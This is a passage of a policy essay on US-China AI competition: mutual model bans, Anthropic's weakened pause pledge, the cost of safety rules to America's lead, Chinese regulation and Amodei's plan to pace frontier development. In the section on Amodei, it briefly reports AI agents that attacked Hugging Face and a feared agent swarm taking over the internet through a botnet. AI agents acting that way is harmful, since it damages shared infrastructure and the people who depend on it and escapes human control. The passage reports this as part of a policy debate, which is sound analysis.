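Neither account reports that Anthropic changed anything, and the company had little commercial reason to. It already barred customers in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere with majority owners based there, as Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee. Chinese researchers had been reaching American models through foreign proxy services, which the authorities tolerated. Anthropic had never agreed to serve these users, so it couldn't win them back by fixing a flaw.

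The US government has long warned that Chinese law can force companies to help the intelligence services. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* describes how Chinese analysts now raise the same concern about American companies. Developers can't address this concern by building better models, because only their governments can change the law.

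Accusations can inform buyers if others can repeat the tests behind them. A laboratory in Singapore or Brazil could repeat CAISI's tests of open-weight models, but foreign laboratories cannot check the distillation figures or the claim about Claude Code in this way.

Buyers who hear many accusations they can't check may stop believing any of them. In the worked example, suppose half the buyers give up and guess, while the other half recognise the Careful state 90 percent of the time. The average q falls from 0.9 to 0.7, and the market value needed for being Careful to pay rises from 50 to 100. The accuser can cause this without improving anything of its own, as in the Pentagon's campaign against Sinovac's vaccine.

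### Bans on each other's models

By mid-2026, the United States and China were already largely closed to each other's most capable models. China had approved no American model for public use, and Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access from China. The US Defense Department and other agencies had banned Chinese models from government systems. MacCarthy adds that some state attorneys general wanted Congress to ban them from all government devices, and that two House committees were investigating the risks.

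American companies could still choose Chinese models. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models accounted for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter. These customers mostly chose the models for their price, but they could have switched to a safer supplier if they had wanted one. A wider ban would remove that option.

Bans can therefore end a race to the top even if everyone stays as concerned about safety as before. Suppose the export market of 60 in the worked example consists of 20 in each of the two states and 20 in the rest of the world. While all buyers can choose freely, being Careful is worth 0.4 × 60 = 24, which exceeds the gain of 20 from being Fast. If each state bans the other's models, each keeps its home customers however reckless it is. The two then compete only for the 20 in the rest of the world, so being Careful is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, which is less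 than the gain from being Fast.

Exclusion also makes safety harder to observe, because a Chinese researcher who can't use Claude can't test it. Shen (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* that AI researchers around the world objected when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June with restrictions aimed at Chinese laboratories, and that the company withdrew part of its enforcement plan.

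Governments may still have good reasons for a ban. A defence ministry shouldn't run software it thinks a rival might control, even if the software is otherwise excellent. But a ban based on nationality covers the rival's safest model as well as its most dangerous one. MacCarthy also suspects a protectionist motive and compares the possible ban to America's tariffs on Chinese electric cars.

He proposes certification instead. A neutral body would set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and authorised auditors would test every model against them. Cloud companies and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face could host a foreign open model only if it had passed. A Chinese developer could then gain access by meeting a safety standard, which it cannot do now. But the scheme would fail if Washington changed the standard whenever a Chinese model met it.

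### The argument that China will win

Opponents of AI regulation in Washington argue that any precaution that slows American companies will let China overtake them. President Trump made this argument after Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quoted Trump as saying, "We're leading China in AI, and frankly I want to keep it that way." David Sacks, who had said that the United States could neither trust China nor verify its promises, warned against deciding to "just hand the whole ball game to China", according to the Associated Press.

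The argument depends on three claims: that coming second would be disastrous, that safety rules would cause enough delay to lose the lead, and that China wouldn't slow down too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the strongest version of the first claim when he said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead, as quoted in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. If he is right, W is so large that no export market could make up for slowing down.

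The argument has already weakened at least one safety measure. In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an order creating a voluntary programme for government testing of powerful models 90 days before release. He cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand and told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead. The order he signed on 2 June was much the same, but with 30 days instead of 90 (Sheehan, 2026, *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*).

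### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the policy's third version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

The competitors were other developers, not states. A Chinese company could count, but American companies were closer rivals. DeepSeek's best model was about eight months behind in CAISI's tests, so OpenAI or Google would normally have ended any significant Anthropic lead long before DeepSeek did. The change is therefore good evidence that competition between firms can lower a safety standard, but weak evidence about competition between the United States and China.

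Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has let it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). Congress could remove the need for such clauses by binding every American developer to the same safety rules. It would need China's agreement only if the rules slowed American companies so much that Chinese companies caught up.

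### How much time safety costs

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried to estimate how much of America's lead would be lost to safety laws like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. He put the cost of testing a model for catastrophic abilities at $25 million and the cost of training one such as GPT-6 at $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1 percent. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time and delay would bring the figure closer to 1 percent, and he allowed another 1 percent for future rules.

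Alexander credited the United States with ten times China's computing power, which he thought was worth a lead of one to two years. Adding 2 percent to the cost of training would reduce the tenfold advantage to about 9.8. If every doubling of computing power buys the same amount of time, his figures imply these losses:

| Added cost of training | Remaining advantage | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
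| 10% | 9.1 times | 15 to 30 days |
| 100% | 5 times | 4 to 7 months |

The last row is the extreme case Alexander raised, in which he is wrong by a factor of ten and there are ten such rules. Even then, the United States would be ahead. His weakest figure is probably the cost of training, which was a guess. If GPT-6 cost a tenth of his lower estimate, the same rules would add roughly 10 or 20 percent to the cost, and the United States would lose weeks instead of days.

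But the calculation treats safety mainly as an expense, and some safety measures also take time. Even a rich developer can't shorten a 90-day test before release. Ninety days is more than a third of DeepSeek's eight-month gap, and 30 days is an eighth. Alexander's estimate is therefore convincing for laws about disclosure and testing alongside development, but it doesn't show that a pause would reduce the lead only slightly. He seems to agree. According to thezvi's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, he supported a global pause in a later essay but opposed stopping unilaterally.

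A developer that delays a release also loses less of its lead than the length of the delay, because it can keep using the model to build the next one. The delay might even slow the rival. mtslive, in *America First*, speculates that if Chinese laboratories build on what American companies release, slower American releases would hold both back, and suggests measuring how much each foreign model depends on American ones. The distillation advisory makes this more plausible. Bessent said in September that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". If that were literally true, slower American releases could not put China ahead.

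Export controls probably affect the lead far more than safety rules do. Alexander cites an estimate that selling advanced chips to China could reduce America's advantage in new computing power from at least tenfold to about twofold. By the same conversion, a drop from tenfold to twofold would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months. Alexander points out that Sacks, who opposes safety regulation because of China, has also worked to loosen chip controls.

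### China's own experience of regulation

Sheehan replies that China has had the world's most burdensome AI rules for four years, and that its companies largely caught up with American ones in the same period. Since 2023, Chinese developers have had to test a public model on thousands of sensitive questions before releasing it, and the model must give the "correct" answer to at least 90 percent.

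The rules slowed companies down at first. Some waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Chinese models were far behind when the rules took effect in mid-2023, and Sheehan says the gap looked likely to widen. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 showed that it had not. Sheehan thinks regulators became quicker and more reasonable as they gained experience with the companies.

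This refutes the claim that a country can't regulate AI heavily and still compete. The rules may still have slowed Chinese companies, because nobody knows how fast they would have moved without them. Sheehan doesn't claim that regulation helped. He thinks capital, researchers and computing power matter much more than policy, and that capital and computing power have since allowed American companies to regain some of their advantage.

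The Chinese rules also differ from the ones that worry Trump. They mostly regulate the public output of finished models, so a company can train its next model while it waits for approval. A rule that stopped training until a laboratory had fixed its containment would burden a company more. Sheehan's evidence does apply to Trump's order, which called for voluntary tests of finished models and was far less strict than any of China's rules.

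### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, is the most prominent attempt to combine safety with competition against China. Amodei argues that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed how badly a swarm can behave. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

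His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for the others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express describes four levels for such an agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause.

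Amodei presents the plan as a way to "encourage a race to the top", and the chief executives of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind quickly endorsed it. His follow-up essay explains how he thinks one company's standards spread to others. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic's strategy also encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence. The mechanism is also limited between states because it depends on companies hiring from the same pool of people, so an engineer who turns down OpenAI for Anthropic puts no pressure on DeepSeek.

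Amodei's plan would restrict China first and seek its cooperation later. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wanted action against distillation. He argued that democracies should slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. But he also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", the Associated Press reported.

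The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Its editorial said Amodei's true aim was to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance. NDTV quotes its warning that exclusion would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". In a separate Global Times article, by Chen, a Fudan University scholar said governance should not be used to lock in existing technological advantages. In this view, Amodei had turned a shared danger into a zero-sum contest in which America's safety depends on China's weakness.

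The newspaper has an obvious interest in looser chip controls, and it overstates its case, since the essay does propose agreements with China. But the newspaper does identify a real problem for a race to the top. Under Amodei's plan, a Chinese company that let outside evaluators into its laboratories would face the same chip controls as one that refused, so American policy would not reward it for matching Anthropic's standard.

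Amodei's best defence is that a leader needs a margin over its rivals to be careful. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports him, because its leader takes more precautions as the gap to the runner-up widens. Fist, Khan and colleagues similarly argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a longer American lead would give the United States more time to manage risks and a stronger position in negotiations. Anthropic had argued in May that tighter chip controls and other measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The United States could spend a year on safety and still be ahead if its lead were 24 months, but not if it were eight.

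But a wider gap may make China less careful. The New Indian Express compares the essay with a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the case that most resembles Amodei's plan, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The newspaper says the sprint ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. By this reasoning, sharing evidence about accidents with Beijing would do more to end the sprint than tightening export controls. Yet by the newspaper's count, the essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data.

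Distrust of Anthropic already gives at least one Chinese developer a reason to keep racing. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote in September that he felt forced to join a "cruel arms race" because other companies would continue whatever he did. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes him as saying that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Anthropic's reputation for safety did not persuade him to trust it with a lead.

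Verification is a problem for both sides. The New Indian Express notes that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 avoided a similar difficulty by banning only nuclear tests that other countries could detect from a distance, which left underground tests legal. Embedded evaluators could see what happens inside a data centre, but China and the United States would each have to admit people the other trusts.

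Each side has also asked the other to move first. Sacks opposed slowing down partly because, he said, China had already rejected the idea. A social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could start only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked on its own companies. The United States could meet that condition without trusting China by requiring American developers to accept embedded evaluators and publishing the evaluators' findings.
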